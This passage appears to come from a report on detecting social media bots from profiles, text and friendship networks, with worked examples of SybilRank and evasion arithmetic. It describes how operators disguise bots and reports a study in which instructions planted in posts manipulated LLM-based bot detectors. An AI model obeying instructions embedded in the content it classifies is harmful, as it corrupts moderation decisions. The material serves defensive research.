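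A generated face is a useful but rare clue. Even a perfect test for generated faces would miss every bot that used a stolen photograph, a cartoon or a landscape.

Both estimates also cover only one older family of generators, whose faces all have their eyes in nearly the same position, which is how Yang, Singh and Menczer found them. Faces from generators that place the eyes more naturally would escape such a test, so the current share could be higher. *Beyond Disinformation*, a 2026 survey of online deception, still cites these two estimates and also mentions research that found fake profile pictures in more than 60 influence operations.

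Looking at the picture yourself is not a reliable substitute. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people tried to tell real photographs from generated ones and were right 54% of the time. The images were deliberately difficult, but a bot operator can also choose the most convincing face from a batch.

Software has trouble too, because platforms resize and compress uploaded pictures. *TrueFake* (2025), a collection of 600,000 images for testing detectors, includes 180,000 that its creators shared through Telegram, Facebook and X, because earlier research had found that such processing significantly reduces detectors' accuracy. Ricker and colleagues tried existing detectors on Twitter's pictures but had to train their own, using images they had first uploaded to Twitter. Anyone adding a picture check to a profile detector should test it on images downloaded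 from the platform where it will be used.

### Followers, badges and posts

A profile's follower count doesn't distinguish fake followers from real ones. Accounts in the ChatGPT botnet had an average of 74 followers, about 14 of which were other bots in the same network. Some operators instead attract real people by promising to follow back anyone who follows them. Operators can also buy accounts that already have followers.

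The verification badge has lost much of its meaning. Twitter awarded badges to notable accounts when Yang and colleagues and the labellers of Katyal's dataset did their work, but X began selling them in late 2022. BotometerLite learned to treat a badge as evidence of a person, so a bot could now get a more human-like score by buying one. Katyal makes a similar point and advises against relying on the badge in a detector trained on current data. Defenders who still use an older model can check how its scores change when they set the badge to "no" for every account.

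Using an old account lowers a bot's average posting rate, because the average is taken over the account's whole lifetime. This is more convenient than posting less, which would shrink the campaign.

### Buying a past

Suppose Jo's operator runs the same campaign from a seven-year-old account that had 300 posts when it changed hands. After 120 days, the profile shows 5,820 posts over 2,675 days, an average of 2.2 a day instead of 46. The campaign is just as intense, but the account's age changes every growth rate the detector uses. Leaving age out of the feature list, as Yang and colleagues did, doesn't prevent this.

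Such accounts are easy to find. In *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*, Beluri, Stivala and colleagues (2024) counted 38,253 accounts for sale on 11 marketplaces between February and June 2024, including 3,319 X accounts. They could inspect 11,457 of the profiles across five platforms. The median X account among these had 2,752 followers, 13 times as many as Jo. They classed 3,769 of the inspected accounts as scammers based on their posts.

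More than 70% of the accounts on offer were created in the previous three and a half years, and fewer than a quarter between 2005 and 2020. A detector that accepted only accounts more than five years old would exclude many of these accounts, but it would also exclude many real people.

Stolen accounts are even harder to detect because their history is genuine. A real person built up the followers and posts, and other real people may have added the account to lists. No field in the profile is false until the thief changes one. Operators can get a similar result by creating accounts and leaving them idle for years.

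### What a sudden change leaves behind

Someone who buys or steals an account usually has to change it before using it for a new purpose. In one case from the 2015 Turkish elections, an account posing as an attractive woman posted romantic quotations until it had 40,000 followers, and its owner then sold it. The buyer deleted the old posts, replaced the name, picture and bio, and used the account to attack a non-governmental organisation. Seven years later it still had 34,000 followers.

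Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer (2020), in *Misleading Repurposing on Twitter*, described this case and looked for others in an archive of 1% of public tweets from 2011 to 2020. The archived tweets came with copies of the account's profile, so they could compare an account before and after it changed its handle. They flagged about 106,000 accounts that may have been repurposed this way.

The clearest sign that an account had been repurposed was that its handle, name and bio all changed thoroughly at once. Deleted posts were another sign, as the post count fell in 32% of the hand-labelled repurposed accounts but in only 5% of the other accounts that had changed their handles. Among accounts that Twitter had linked to state-backed operations, repurposed accounts were more likely to have gone quiet for a long time before the change, but the researchers did not find this among popular accounts.

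A profile-only detector that keeps earlier copies of the profile can use all of these signs and also calculate a recent posting rate. With a copy from the day the seven-year-old account changed hands, the defender can subtract 300 posts from 5,820 and divide by 120 days to get 46 posts a day, a rate that the lifetime average had hidden. BotometerLite and Katyal's forest can't do this because each scores a single copy of the profile.

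An outsider has to start collecting these copies before the change happens. Each weekly check of 10,000 profiles on X would cost about $100.

People also change their profiles abruptly for innocent reasons, such as marrying, changing careers or renaming a hobby page. About 13% of the accounts in the archive had changed their handles at some point. Elmas and colleagues tested their classifiers on popular accounts that had all rewritten their names and bios. Of the accounts the best classifiers flagged, about 92% had been repurposed, but this figure is high mainly because most accounts in the test had been. Each classifier also wrongly flagged between 36% and 55% of the accounts that had not been repurposed. These were the hardest innocent cases to classify, and the researchers advise having an expert check every result.

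An operator who keeps an account's old identity leaves much less evidence in the profile. Elmas and colleagues found 43 Russian troll accounts that at first looked like those of ordinary, politically neutral people and later added political views to their bios. They did not count these accounts as repurposed, because each still seemed to belong to the same person.

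## Detecting bots from text alone, and how text is disguised

An account with a well-disguised profile still has to post the campaign's messages. For years, text-only detectors benefited from bots' repetitive writing. Language models now let operators produce varied, fluent posts easily, so many researchers try to detect machine-written text, which is not quite the same as detecting bots.

### Machine-written text and automated accounts

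A machine may have written a post whether or not software runs the account, so there are four possible combinations.

| | A person runs the account | Software runs the account |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote the text | Someone complaining about a late train | A bot that keeps posting an advert its owner wrote |
| A machine wrote the text | Someone who had a chatbot translate or polish a post | A bot that posts replies from a language model |

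A detector of machine-written text would miss the advertising bot and flag the person who used a chatbot. In 2023, Yang and Menczer looked for bots by searching Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when refusing a request. They found it in tweets from 9,112 accounts, checked 100 of them by hand, and judged that 76 probably belonged to people who had posted or shared ChatGPT's output.

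People may also spread a campaign's machine-written text on purpose. *IO Factory* (2026), which simulates influence campaigns, describes "cyborg propaganda", in which human accounts post AI content that someone else has shaped centrally. Even if a text detector correctly identified every such post as machine-written, the accounts wouldn't be bots.

Even a flawless detector of machine-written text could be a poor bot detector, because people post machine-written text too. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 accounts are bots, and that all the bots and 10% of the 950 people post machine-written text. The detector would flag 145 accounts, and 95 of them would belong to people. The problem grows as more people write with AI. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found a substantial increase in AI-generated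 text on social media since 2022.

Human readers are poor at spotting AI-written posts. SMC España's *Las personas apenas distinguen los mensajes políticos generados por IA* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,122 people tried to tell real posts about the 2024 US presidential debate from AI-written ones. They identified the AI-written posts in 58.6% of comparisons, only slightly better than chance. They did worse on posts for X than on posts for TikTok, and they tended to assume that people had written the negative posts. Anyone who labels accounts by how their posts sound will probably make many mistakes.

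### Counting links and repeated posts

The simplest text detectors count how many posts contain links or hashtags and how many repeat earlier posts, ignoring what the posts mean. Counts like these worked on older bots, which often used many hashtags, the same positive words and very simple replies. The counts are also quick to compute, and a moderator can check them by looking at the account.

Operators have two old ways to disguise these signals. They can mix in ordinary posts or vary the wording.

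A bot that mixes in ordinary posts needs many of them to evade a detector that measures the share of posts with links. If a bot posts 10 links a day and nothing else, adding *x* ordinary posts a day lowers its link share to 10 / (10 + *x*), which is below 25% only when *x* is more than 30.

| Link share must be below | Ordinary posts to add each day | Total posts each day |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | 21 |
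| 25% | 31 | 41 |
| 10% | 91 | 101 |

To get below 25%, the bot has to post about four times as often, and posting rate is a profile signal. At 41 posts a day, its rate would be close to Jo Harbour's 46. The operator could keep the total at 10 by posting only two links a day, but that would cut the campaign's links by four-fifths. Five accounts could post two links each, but the operator would need five believable profiles, and all five accounts would be promoting the same site.

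Posting ordinary content also doesn't hide where a bot's links lead. In the ChatGPT botnet that Yang and Menczer studied, only about 3% of the tweets linked to the three suspicious websites the bots promoted, so a rule based on link share would have missed these accounts. The researchers noticed the three sites while checking accounts by hand, then found all 1,140 bots by collecting the accounts that linked to any of them.

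Language models have made the ordinary posts much easier to write. The Clemson University report *digital yard signs* describes a network of at least 686 AI-run accounts that produced more than 130,000 posts to try to influence the 2024 US election. According to Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024), the accounts also replied to posts about professional and college sports to appear more legitimate. In *TeleTwin* (2026), a simulation of Telegram for testing detectors, each fake channel publishes ten ordinary posts a day, which a language model writes in response to real headlines, and pushes the campaign's message at four set times.

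### Varying the wording

A simple way to find repeated posts is to measure their *Jaccard similarity*, which is the number of distinct words two posts share divided by the number of distinct words in both posts combined. Two identical posts score 1. One of Jo's posts is "The port deal will cost every family here. Share this". A reworded version might be "Local households will pay for the port agreement. Pass it on". The two share only "the", "port" and "will" out of 18 distinct words, so their similarity is 0.17.

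Many campaigns used to repeat their messages because rewording them took effort. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, a 2022 study of campaigns that pose as grassroots movements, found similar patterns in all of them. It argues that these patterns are hard to hide because any campaign has to coordinate its messages and the people who run the accounts often have little motivation to make each one distinctive. A language model largely removes the second obstacle because it can reword a message hundreds of times with little effort. By 2023, *Lost in Transformation*, a study of campaigns written by language models, had warned that simple similarity measures could no longer detect them.

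The first difficulty remains, because the reworded posts still have to attack the port deal. A campaign against a particular organisation also has to keep naming it. *TeleTwin* tests this with two sets of fictional campaigns. One is about invented organisations, whose unusual names make the posts easy to match, and the other spreads vague claims with no distinctive name.

A defender can also compare posts by meaning instead of shared words. That would group Jo's two versions together, but also with posts from residents who really do oppose the port deal.

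### Neural networks, and a botnet that they missed

A neural network can learn from all the words in a post, including the content that counts discard. In *Deep Neural Networks for Bot Detection*, Kudugunta and Ferrara (2018) trained a network that processes a single tweet word by word to classify its author. It reached an AUC above 0.96, but its input also included metadata, so the figure doesn't show how well text works alone.

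Later detectors used *fine-tuned* language models, which have already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text and which researchers then train further on labelled posts. In January 2023, OpenAI released a detector of this kind for machine-written text. Yang and Menczer tested it and GPTZero, a commercial detector, on their botnet and, for comparison, on 1,140 human accounts whose tweets dated from years before ChatGPT.

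GPTZero gave the bots' text a probability of being machine-written close to zero, even for posts in which ChatGPT had identified itself. OpenAI's detector also failed at first. Its web page required at least 1,000 characters, so the researchers joined each bot's tweets into one long text, and most of these texts also scored near zero. The detector did better when the researchers scored tweets separately and averaged the scores for each account. Bots averaged 57.7 out of 100 and people 48.6. Classifying accounts above 52.7 as bots gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.84.

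The same method failed on ordinary Twitter accounts. Yang and Menczer applied it to 1,986 accounts from a random sample of tweets, and it flagged 815 of them, or 41%. They manually checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the detector gave "thank you" and "amen" scores above 60. Half the accounts in the first test were bots, whereas bots that used language models were probably rare on Twitter at the time. OpenAI later withdrew the detector because it could not reliably distinguish AI-generated text from human writing.

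Of the 1,205 tweets that accidentally revealed the botnet's use of a model, about 81% were refusals to write something harmful. A more careful operator could remove such posts with a simple keyword filter or use a model that refuses less. Another network's posts contained so many mistakes that a researcher quoted in DW's *AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election* (2024) thought nobody was reading them before they went out. The AI botnets that researchers know about may therefore be easier to detect than the ones they haven't found.

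### Training on imitations of real people

To give their detector harder examples, Trokhymovych and colleagues had two language models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users, writing replies in the same conversations and at about the same length. This produced 263,594 pairs of real and generated messages in 17 languages. They trained on messages from most of the users and tested on messages from the others. They also tested on the ChatGPT botnet, which was not in any detector's training data.

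The table gives the AUC of four detectors. Binoculars, which uses a pair of language models to measure how predictable a text is, needs no training examples. The second detector is a model fine-tuned on an earlier collection, made mostly by rephrasing real posts. The last two were trained on the new imitations. One uses hand-chosen linguistic features, and the other is a fine-tuned multilingual model called mBERT.

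| Detector | One imitated message | One post from the botnet test | All posts by an account in the botnet test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.665 | 0.550 | 0.688 |
| Trained on rephrased posts | 0.700 | 0.582 | 0.744 |
| Linguistic features | 0.858 | 0.602 | 0.907 |
| Fine-tuned mBERT | 0.961 | 0.720 | 0.989 |

The detector trained on rephrased posts had an AUC of 0.974 on data of the same kind but only 0.582 on the botnet, so good results on such data can carry over very badly. Training on realistic imitations worked clearly better. It was also a fairer test than fine-tuning on the botnet itself, where a model could do well just by learning the bots' cryptocurrency vocabulary.

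The best detector on imitated messages still did worse on short ones, scoring 0.920 on those under 50 characters and 0.990 on those longer than 150. It scored 0.733 in Chinese, much lower than in any other language. Text from the larger of the two models was slightly harder to detect, as were imitations based on examples of the user's earlier replies. Operators can now use much stronger models than these two.

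The generated messages also contained far fewer links than the real ones (0.6% compared with 4.2%). On this data, a rule that treated links as a sign of a bot would have flagged real messages more often than generated ones. In the rewriting test described earlier, Katyal also reduced a content detector's accuracy by changing links and other surface features.

Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that their detector may struggle with more advanced bots, because the botnet dates from 2023 and revealed itself. They say that nobody should use their models to ban accounts automatically, and they recommend retraining the detector regularly on text from new language models. Retraining is risky if an operator can get misleading examples into the training data. Najari and Rafiei (2024) included this situation in their tests of a text-based detector in *Adversarial Botometer*.

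### How weak evidence adds up

On the botnet test, the fine-tuned mBERT model had an AUC of 0.72 on single posts and 0.989 on whole accounts. An account's score was just the average of its posts' scores. Averaging helps because chance variation between posts partly cancels out, while a consistent difference between bots and people remains.

Suppose that people's posts score 0.40 on average and bots' posts 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.12 in both groups. Individual posts overlap a great deal. If scores follow a normal distribution and each post is independent of the others, the standard deviation of an average over *n* posts is 0.12 / √*n*. The AUC is then

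AUC = Φ(0.10 × √*n* / (0.12 × √2)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value.

| Posts averaged | AUC if posts are independent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.996 |

With 20 posts from each account, mBERT actually reached about 0.97, which the formula predicts for only 10 independent posts. One likely reason is that posts by the same person resemble one another. If someone's formal style makes one post look machine-written, it will probably do the same to the next 19, so collecting more posts won't correct the error.

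By the same arithmetic, ordinary posts can hide a bot unless the detector has many more posts to score. If a bot copies three-quarters of its posts from real people, its average score falls from 0.50 to about 0.425, and the gap between it and a person shrinks from 0.10 to 0.025. The AUC depends on the gap multiplied by √*n*, so with a quarter of the gap, the detector needs 16 times as many posts to do as well, or 320 instead of 20.

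However, if a language model writes the ordinary posts, they score 0.50 like the rest and the gap doesn't shrink. Machine-written filler about sport can lower a bot's link share, but it also gives a detector of machine-written text more evidence. Copied posts don't have this drawback, though a search for duplicates may find the originals.

### Asking a language model to judge an account

A general-purpose language model can also act as the detector. The defender gives it an account's posts, usually with some profile data, and asks whether the account is a bot. The model needs few or no labelled examples and can give a reason for its answer, though the answer may be wrong even when the reason is plausible.

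In *What Does the Bot Say?* (2024), Feng, Wan and colleagues found that language models tuned on just 1,000 labelled examples outperformed earlier detectors by up to 9.1%. But when the researchers used language models to alter bots' accounts, the performance of existing detectors fell by up to 29.6%.

*Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (Orenstein and Birman, 2026) tested three small open models on 1,000 bot and 1,000 genuine Twitter accounts. The input included profile metadata as well as all the tweets, so the test did not measure detection from text alone. Llama classified 91% of the accounts correctly and Gemma 89%. Mistral labelled almost every account human and caught only 4.5% of the bots.

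Rewriting the bots' posts reduced Llama's accuracy to between 81% and 89%, depending on the method, and Gemma's to between 57% and 64%. Posts that contained instructions to the detector reduced accuracy more, to between 42% and 57% for both models. Guessing would give 50%. Unlike detectors that count links, a language model may follow instructions in the posts, because it receives the posts and its task as one stream of text.

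Orenstein and Birman found no single defence that worked against every attack. They then built a system in which several models vote on whether an account's text looks manipulated. If the vote is yes, the detector gets extra instructions for resisting manipulation. The first two rows of the table are averages for Llama and Gemma, and the last is for the combined system.

| Condition | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
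|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attacks | 90.0% | 92.9% | 12.9% |
| After the attacks | 72.5% | 56.1% | 11.1% |
| With the combined defence | 86.2% | 85.5% | 13.0% |

The defence recovered most of the lost recall, but a false positive rate of 13% is high for a real platform. If 50 of 1,000 accounts were bots, the system would catch about 43 and wrongly flag about 124 people, so roughly three in four flagged accounts would belong to real people.

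The accuracy measured before any attack may also be too high. In a poster about the same experiments, Orenstein and Birman point out that the accounts come from a collection published in 2021, before the models were trained, so the models may already have seen them. When they repeated the test without an attack about six months later, Llama's accuracy had dropped to 85% and Gemma's to 79%. They suspect that updates to the models caused the drop. Anyone who uses a language model this way should record the exact version and test it again after every change.

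### Looking for campaigns instead of single accounts

Text can still reveal a campaign when no single post or account does. Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, scored individual messages and then looked for patterns across users, topics and time periods. To test the method, Grimme inserted GPT-generated messages into real streams of posts. A fine-tuned RoBERTa model was the best message detector, and combining its results recovered clear patterns from the simulated campaigns.

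This can work even with an unreliable detector. Suppose people publish 1,000 posts about the port deal in a normal hour, and the detector wrongly flags about 50 of them (5%), with a standard deviation of about 7. If a campaign adds 60 machine-written posts and the detector catches 36, the total rises to about 86, more than five standard deviations above normal. If the campaign adds only 10 posts, the detector catches about six, too few to stand out.

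*Lost in Transformation* similarly found in 2023 that classifiers of limited reliability could still detect campaigns as long as a large amount of artificial content appeared at the same time. An operator can avoid this by posting more slowly, but a campaign that has to influence people before a vote may not have time.

Grimme also applied the method to real posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found increasing amounts of AI-generated content, along with coordinated activity across users, time periods and emerging topics. These results are harder to interpret than those from the simulations, because Grimme knew which simulated messages were artificial, but nobody knows this for the election posts. Some of the increase could come from people using AI to write their own posts, and real supporters also coordinate.

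A peak in machine-written posts doesn't show which accounts are bots either. In the port deal example, 50 of the 86 flagged posts are by people unconnected to the campaign. A moderator would know that something unusual was happening in that hour but would need more evidence before acting against any one account.

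## Detecting bots from the network alone, and how connections are disguised

Network-based detection relies on the fact that an operator can write a bot's bio and posts without anyone's help, but a friendship needs another person's agreement. Researchers usually call a false account a *Sybil*, meaning one of many identities controlled by a single party, and a link between a Sybil and a genuine account an *attack edge*. An operator can easily create a thousand Sybils and link them to one another, but persuading a thousand strangers to accept them should be much harder. If so, there will be few attack edges, and a detector can look for a group of accounts with unusually few links to the rest of the network.

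Early detectors looked for it with random walks, which move from account to account by following a random link at each step. *SoK* (Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, 2013), a survey of these methods, describes one called SybilLimit. In a network with *m* links, each account starts about √*m* short walks and records the last link of each. One account accepts another if their lists share a link. With a million links, two lists of 1,000 links picked at random overlap about 63% of the time, and longer lists overlap more often. Walks that start among the Sybils seldom cross an attack edge, so a Sybil's list rarely overlaps with a genuine account's.

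### How SybilRank works

Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, turned the idea into a ranking that a large platform can compute. Their detector, SybilRank, needs a list of mutual friendships and a few accounts that staff have checked by hand, known as *trust seeds*. It has four steps:

1. Divide a fixed amount of trust equally among the seeds.
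2. In each round, have every account split all its trust equally among its friends and collect what they send back.
3. Stop after about log *n* rounds, where *n* is the number of accounts.
4. Divide each account's trust by its number of friends, and rank the accounts by the result. The lowest are the suspects.

If T(*u*) is the trust of account *u* and deg(*u*) its number of friends, step 2 gives account *v* a new trust of

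T′(*v*) = Σ T(*u*) / deg(*u*), summed over the friends *u* of *v*.

The rounds must stop early because trust would otherwise spread until each account's share depended only on its number of friends, and step 4 would then give every account the same score. After a few rounds, trust has spread through the genuine region but little of it has crossed the attack edges. Step 4 keeps accounts from ranking high just because they have many friends.

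An account's score is its trust divided by its number of friends. Under the formula, its score in each round is the average of its friends' scores in the previous round, which makes small examples easy to work by hand.

### Ten accounts by hand

Suppose A to F are genuine accounts, all friends with one another except for the pairs A–D, B–E and C–F. W, X, Y and Z are Sybils, also all friends with one another. The only attack edge is between F and W, because F accepted W's friend request. Staff have checked A and B, which start with 400 units of trust each. An account's score is its trust divided by its number of friends, so A and B, with four friends each, start with a score of 100.

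C's friends are A, B, D and E, so in round 1 its score is (100 + 100 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 50. F has the same four friends plus W, so it gets 200 / 5 = 40. W stays at zero because none of its friends had any trust. In round 2, W gets a quarter of F's 40, which is 10.

| Round | A, B | C | D, E | F | W | X, Y, Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
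| 2 | 35 | 25 | 35 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 28.8 | 35 | 28.8 | 30 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 30.6 | 28.8 | 30.6 | 24 | 10 | 3.9 |

After four rounds, the lowest genuine account has a score of 24 and the highest Sybil has 10, so the ranking is perfect.

Two variations give the Sybils more genuine friends. In the first, they stay friends with one another and each also has one genuine friend (W–F, X–C, Y–D and Z–E). In the second, they drop their links to one another and each has two genuine friends. W and X are friends with C and F, while Y and Z are friends with D and E. The table gives the scores after four rounds.

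| Account | 1 attack edge | 4 attack edges | 8 attack edges, no links between Sybils |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 30.6 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| D, E | 30.6 | 20.8 | 20.7 |
| C | 28.8 | 18.9 | 16.6 |
| F | 24.0 | 18.9 | 16.6 |
| W | 10.0 | 14.8 | 26.2 |
| X | 3.9 | 14.8 | 26.2 |
| Y, Z | 3.9 | 12.7 | 17.7 |
| Conductance of the Sybil group | 0.08 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

With four attack edges, the order is still right, but the gap between the two groups shrinks from 14 points to about 4. With eight, W and X rank above the accounts that staff checked, and the two people who befriended them come last. The AUC is 0.33, worse than guessing.

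The averaging rule explains the failure. W's only friends are C and F, so W's score is always the score that C and F had one round earlier. The order depends on when the rounds stop, and after three rounds W and X would have come last. But nothing in their links consistently marks them as false.

The last row gives the Sybils' *conductance*, which is the number of links leaving the group divided by the total of its members' friend counts. With one attack edge, one link leaves the group and the friend counts add up to 13, so the conductance is 1/13, or about 0.08. A low value means a tight group with few outside links. SybilRank relies on the Sybils forming such a group.

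### Eleven million accounts at Tuenti

Cao and colleagues tested SybilRank on Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network. Tuenti had 14 full-time employees dealing with fake accounts, mainly by checking accounts that users had reported. Only about 5% of the accounts they inspected were fake. The researchers ran SybilRank on Tuenti's friendship network from August 2011, which had 11.3 million accounts and 1.4 billion links, and the computation took 20 hours.

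They then inspected the 2,000 accounts at the bottom of the ranking, and all were fake. Further up, they checked 100 random accounts from each band of 50,000. Almost all of the lowest 50,000 were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. Above that, the share dropped abruptly to about 50% and then 10%. Reviewing the lowest 200,000 would take Tuenti's staff about 570 hours and uncover about 180,000 fakes. Finding that many through user reports would take 10,300 hours.

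Most of the lowest 50,000 accounts had ten friends or fewer, but hundreds had more than 100. A detector that used only the friend count in the profile would have missed those hundreds, so the pattern of links provided additional information.

These figures measure precision. Cao and colleagues also estimated how many fakes the whole network contained but couldn't publish the number because it was confidential, so SybilRank's recall is unknown. The abrupt drop suggests that many fakes ranked higher, and the researchers attribute the drop to fakes that had befriended many real users. They left very new accounts out of the ranking because a genuine newcomer has few friends and would look like a Sybil.

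### A bot network or a residents' association

Even when Sybils cluster, genuine people may cluster too. In *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010) compared four detectors that predate SybilRank and found that all four worked in much the same way, ranking the close-knit community around a trusted account above everyone else.

To see when this fails, they built a network of 512 genuine accounts and attached 256 Sybils to it with 40 links. They then rearranged the genuine friendships step by step until the 512 accounts formed two communities joined by only five links. Each account kept the same number of friends, but the AUC of all four detectors fell to nearly 0.5. By then, a genuine account in the other community was no easier to reach from the trusted account than a Sybil was. Across eight real networks, the detectors also did worse where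 the communities were more distinct (a correlation of −0.81).

Jo Harbour's 150 interlinked followers pose this problem, because a residents' association can look just like a cluster of Sybils. SybilRank addresses it by placing seeds in every large community. At Tuenti, software divided the network into communities, and staff then checked a few accounts in each. If staff verified a few of Jo's followers as real residents, trust would start inside the group and its members would rank normally. A small association could easily go without a seed, though.

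The position of the attack edges matters as well as their number. When Viswanath and colleagues placed the Sybils' links close to the trusted account in a network of 514 Facebook users, the AUC fell well below 0.5. Cao and colleagues found that SybilRank withstood such placement better than five other methods, but its performance still declined. Platforms should therefore use many trusted seed accounts and keep them secret.

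Alvisi and colleagues conclude that these methods should aim for less than classifying every account. A detector could instead list the accounts that a known genuine user has good reason to trust. Accounts missing from the list would be considered unverified rather than suspect, which is fairer to people with few friends. By contrast, SybilLimit first removes accounts with fewer than five links, which eliminated over 85% of the accounts in one network of Wikipedia editors.

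### Whether real Sybils cluster

Evidence from Renren, a Chinese social network similar to Facebook, undermined the founding assumption. Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011), in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, examined 667,723 Sybils that Renren had banned. Only 20% had any Sybil friends (the paper's introduction puts the figure at just under 30%), and the rest had befriended only genuine users.

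Most of the Sybils that had Sybil friends belonged to one connected group of 63,541. It contained 134,941 links between Sybils and 9,848,881 attack edges, or 73 attack edges for each internal link. Its conductance works out to 0.97, close to that of the worked example in which SybilRank failed. Every other connected group also had more attack edges than internal links.

The links between Sybils seem to have been accidental. They were scattered almost at random through each account's history, whereas operators who wanted to make the accounts look established would have created these links before sending any requests to strangers. Yang, Wilson and colleagues think that the operators' software looked for popular users to befriend and sometimes picked another Sybil, which accepted because Sybils accept nearly everyone.

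The way Renren found these accounts could have biased the result. About 100,000 came from a new detector that looks for accounts whose friends aren't friends with one another, which favours Sybils that don't cluster. Renren had caught the others by different means, including their IP addresses, spam content and user complaints. But even if none of the 100,000 had a Sybil friend, leaving them out would raise the share of Sybils with a Sybil friend only from 20% to about 24%.

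At Tuenti, by contrast, Cao and colleagues found that the fakes were densely connected to one another. One reason may be that people could join Tuenti only by invitation, so every fake account started with a link to whoever had invited it. The samples also differ, because the Tuenti fakes came from the bottom of SybilRank's own list, where accounts with many genuine friends would rarely appear. Both networks probably had both kinds of Sybil, but nobody has published the proportions.

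Alvisi and colleagues simulated a Renren-style attack on a network of Facebook users and tested five detectors. The detectors' AUCs ranged from 0.34 to 0.49, so all five did worse than guessing. SybilRank wasn't among them, but judging by the averaging rule, it would probably have had the same trouble.

A second simulation shows how few attack edges an operator needs to hide Sybils. Alvisi and colleagues attached an exact copy of a Facebook network, representing 63,392 Sybils, to the original. With 8,119 attack edges, the conductance of the combined network fell from 0.020 to 0.005, a clear sign of two separate regions. With 81,434 attack edges, only about 1.3 genuine friends per Sybil, conductance returned to 0.020 and that sign disappeared.

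### How readily people accept strangers

Whether attack edges stay rare depends on how people respond to friend requests. Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues measured this in *The Socialbot Network* (2011) by running 102 bots on Facebook for eight weeks. People accepted 3,055 (36%) of the bots' 8,570 friend requests. Facebook blocked 20% of the bots, and according to Cao and colleagues, users had flagged almost all of those.

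Each bot gained about 30 genuine friends on average, compared with 1.3 in the simulation. People were also more likely to accept a bot's friend request if they already had friends in common with it, so each acceptance improved the bot's chances with that person's friends.

Renren's users were more careful, accepting 26% of requests from Sybils compared with 79% of those from genuine users. Yang, Wilson and colleagues take this as evidence that most people can recognise a Sybil, but an operator can make up for refusals by sending more requests. At a 26% acceptance rate, an operator has to send about 600 requests to get an account 155 genuine friends, the average in Renren's largest Sybil group.

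### Learning from refused requests

Those 600 requests leave about 445 refusals. A follow graph contains only the links that formed, but the platform also knows about the requests that people declined or ignored. Renren used this information in its new detector. The published version flags an account if it meets three conditions:

- people accept fewer than half of its friend requests
- it sends more than 20 requests an hour
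- its *clustering coefficient* is below 0.01

The clustering coefficient is the share of possible friendships among an account's friends that exist. Someone with 50 friends has 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 possible pairs. The genuine users in the study averaged 0.0386, which would mean about 47 of those pairs are friends. The Sybils averaged 0.0006, or less than one pair. This measure works in the case where SybilRank fails, because a Sybil that befriends strangers gets friends who don't know one another.

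On 1,000 Sybils and 1,000 genuine accounts, the three conditions together caught 98.7% of the Sybils and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the genuine accounts. Renren began using an adjustable version in August 2010 and banned about 100,000 accounts with it in six months. According to the longer journal version of the study by Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2014), complaints about wrongful bans equalled about 1.5% of the accounts banned, and nearly half of the complaints were about accounts that really were Sybils. The complaint figure omits any wrongly banned users who didn't complain.

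The speed condition would be the easiest to get around. The bots in the Facebook experiment sent an average of 84 requests each in eight weeks, or 1.5 a day. The acceptance condition is harder to get around without real friends. A Sybil can raise its acceptance rate by sending requests to other Sybils, which always accept, but that creates the clusters that SybilRank is designed to detect. For this reason, Alvisi and colleagues recommend combining simple checks with graph methods.

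How well the combination works depends on how many strangers accept. If 10% do, a Sybil that sends 100 requests to strangers gains 10 friends. To raise its overall acceptance rate to 50%, it must send another 80 requests that other Sybils accept, because (10 + 80) / (100 + 80) = 50%. The table repeats the calculation for the rates on Renren and Facebook.

| Strangers who accept | Sybil friends needed per 100 requests to strangers | Sybil friends per genuine friend |
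|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 8.0 |
| 26% (Renren) | 48 | 1.8 |
| 36% (Facebook experiment) | 28 | 0.8 |

The rule forces Sybils into tight clusters at 10%, but at 36% a Sybil can pass with more genuine friends than false ones, which would make its cluster hard to find.

*Friend or Faux* (2020) describes *SybilEdge*, a later Facebook detector that uses differences in how people respond to friend requests from fake and real users. It reached an AUC above 0.9 on new users who had sent only a few requests, a group SybilRank had to leave out. But only the platform can use either method, because outsiders can't see refused requests.

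*Integro* also improves on SybilRank. It uses users' activity to predict which genuine users are likely to accept fakes, then gives those users' links less weight so that less trust flows through them. In the failed example above, it would ideally reduce the weight of links to the four people who had befriended Sybils. Boshmaf (2016) reports that Integro was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank at Tuenti. Since precision can't exceed 100%, SybilRank's must have been about 10% or lower wherever the gain was that large. Because Integro also uses activity data, it doesn't rely on the network alone.

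### What a friends list reveals to an outsider

An outsider who has no seeds or data on refused requests can still examine the links among an account's friends. Kolomeets, Chechulin and Kotenko (2021), in *Bot detection by friends graph in social networks*, did this on VKontakte, a Russian network similar to Facebook. They bought likes from three companies and collected the 2,461 accounts that supplied them. For comparison, they took 3,031 genuine users from ten groups on topics such as hockey, cycling and software.

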